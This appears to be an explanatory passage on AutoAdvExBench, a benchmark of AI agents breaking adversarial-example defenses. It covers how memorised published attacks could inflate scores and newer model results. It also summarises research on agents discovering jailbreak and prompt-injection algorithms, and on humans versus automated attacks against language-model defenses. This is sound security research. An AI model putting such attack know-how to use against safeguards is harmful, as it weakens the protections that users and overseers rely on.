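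However, the agents failed on four of the six defenses from the 2020 study even though working attacks were available online, including an especially simple one on EMPIR. They also lowered the accuracy of one version of Sabre only from 99.4% to 99.2%, although Carlini had described how to break each release of that defense. If the models had memorized these attacks, they could not use them reliably. This fits the step-by-step results, because knowing which loss to use does not help an agent that cannot get the defense to run.

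Published attacks on the benchmark's defenses will become a bigger problem as agents get better at handling code, because an agent that can run every defense could benefit from anything it learned in training about attacking them. Later models have also had more opportunity to learn from the 2024 attacks that broke Sabre and "ensemble everything everywhere", two of the newest defenses in the benchmark. A high score from a recent model would be hard to interpret without a separate score for defenses published after its training data ends.

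### Later models and other attack-designing agents

As of October 2026, the newest model with published results on AutoAdvExBench seems to be Claude Opus 4, from May 2025. It broke more than twice as many real-world defenses as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the previous year, although the two scored almost the same on the exercises. The low scores from 2025 are therefore a poor guide to what current models could do, particularly since many of the failures were ordinary programming problems.

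*Claudini* (2026) reports that language-model agents discovered attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing methods on tests of jailbreaks and prompt injections. Jailbreaks make a model ignore its safety rules, and prompt injections hide instructions in the text it reads. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) compared automated attacks with human testers on the same language-model defenses and found that the humans succeeded in every scenario.
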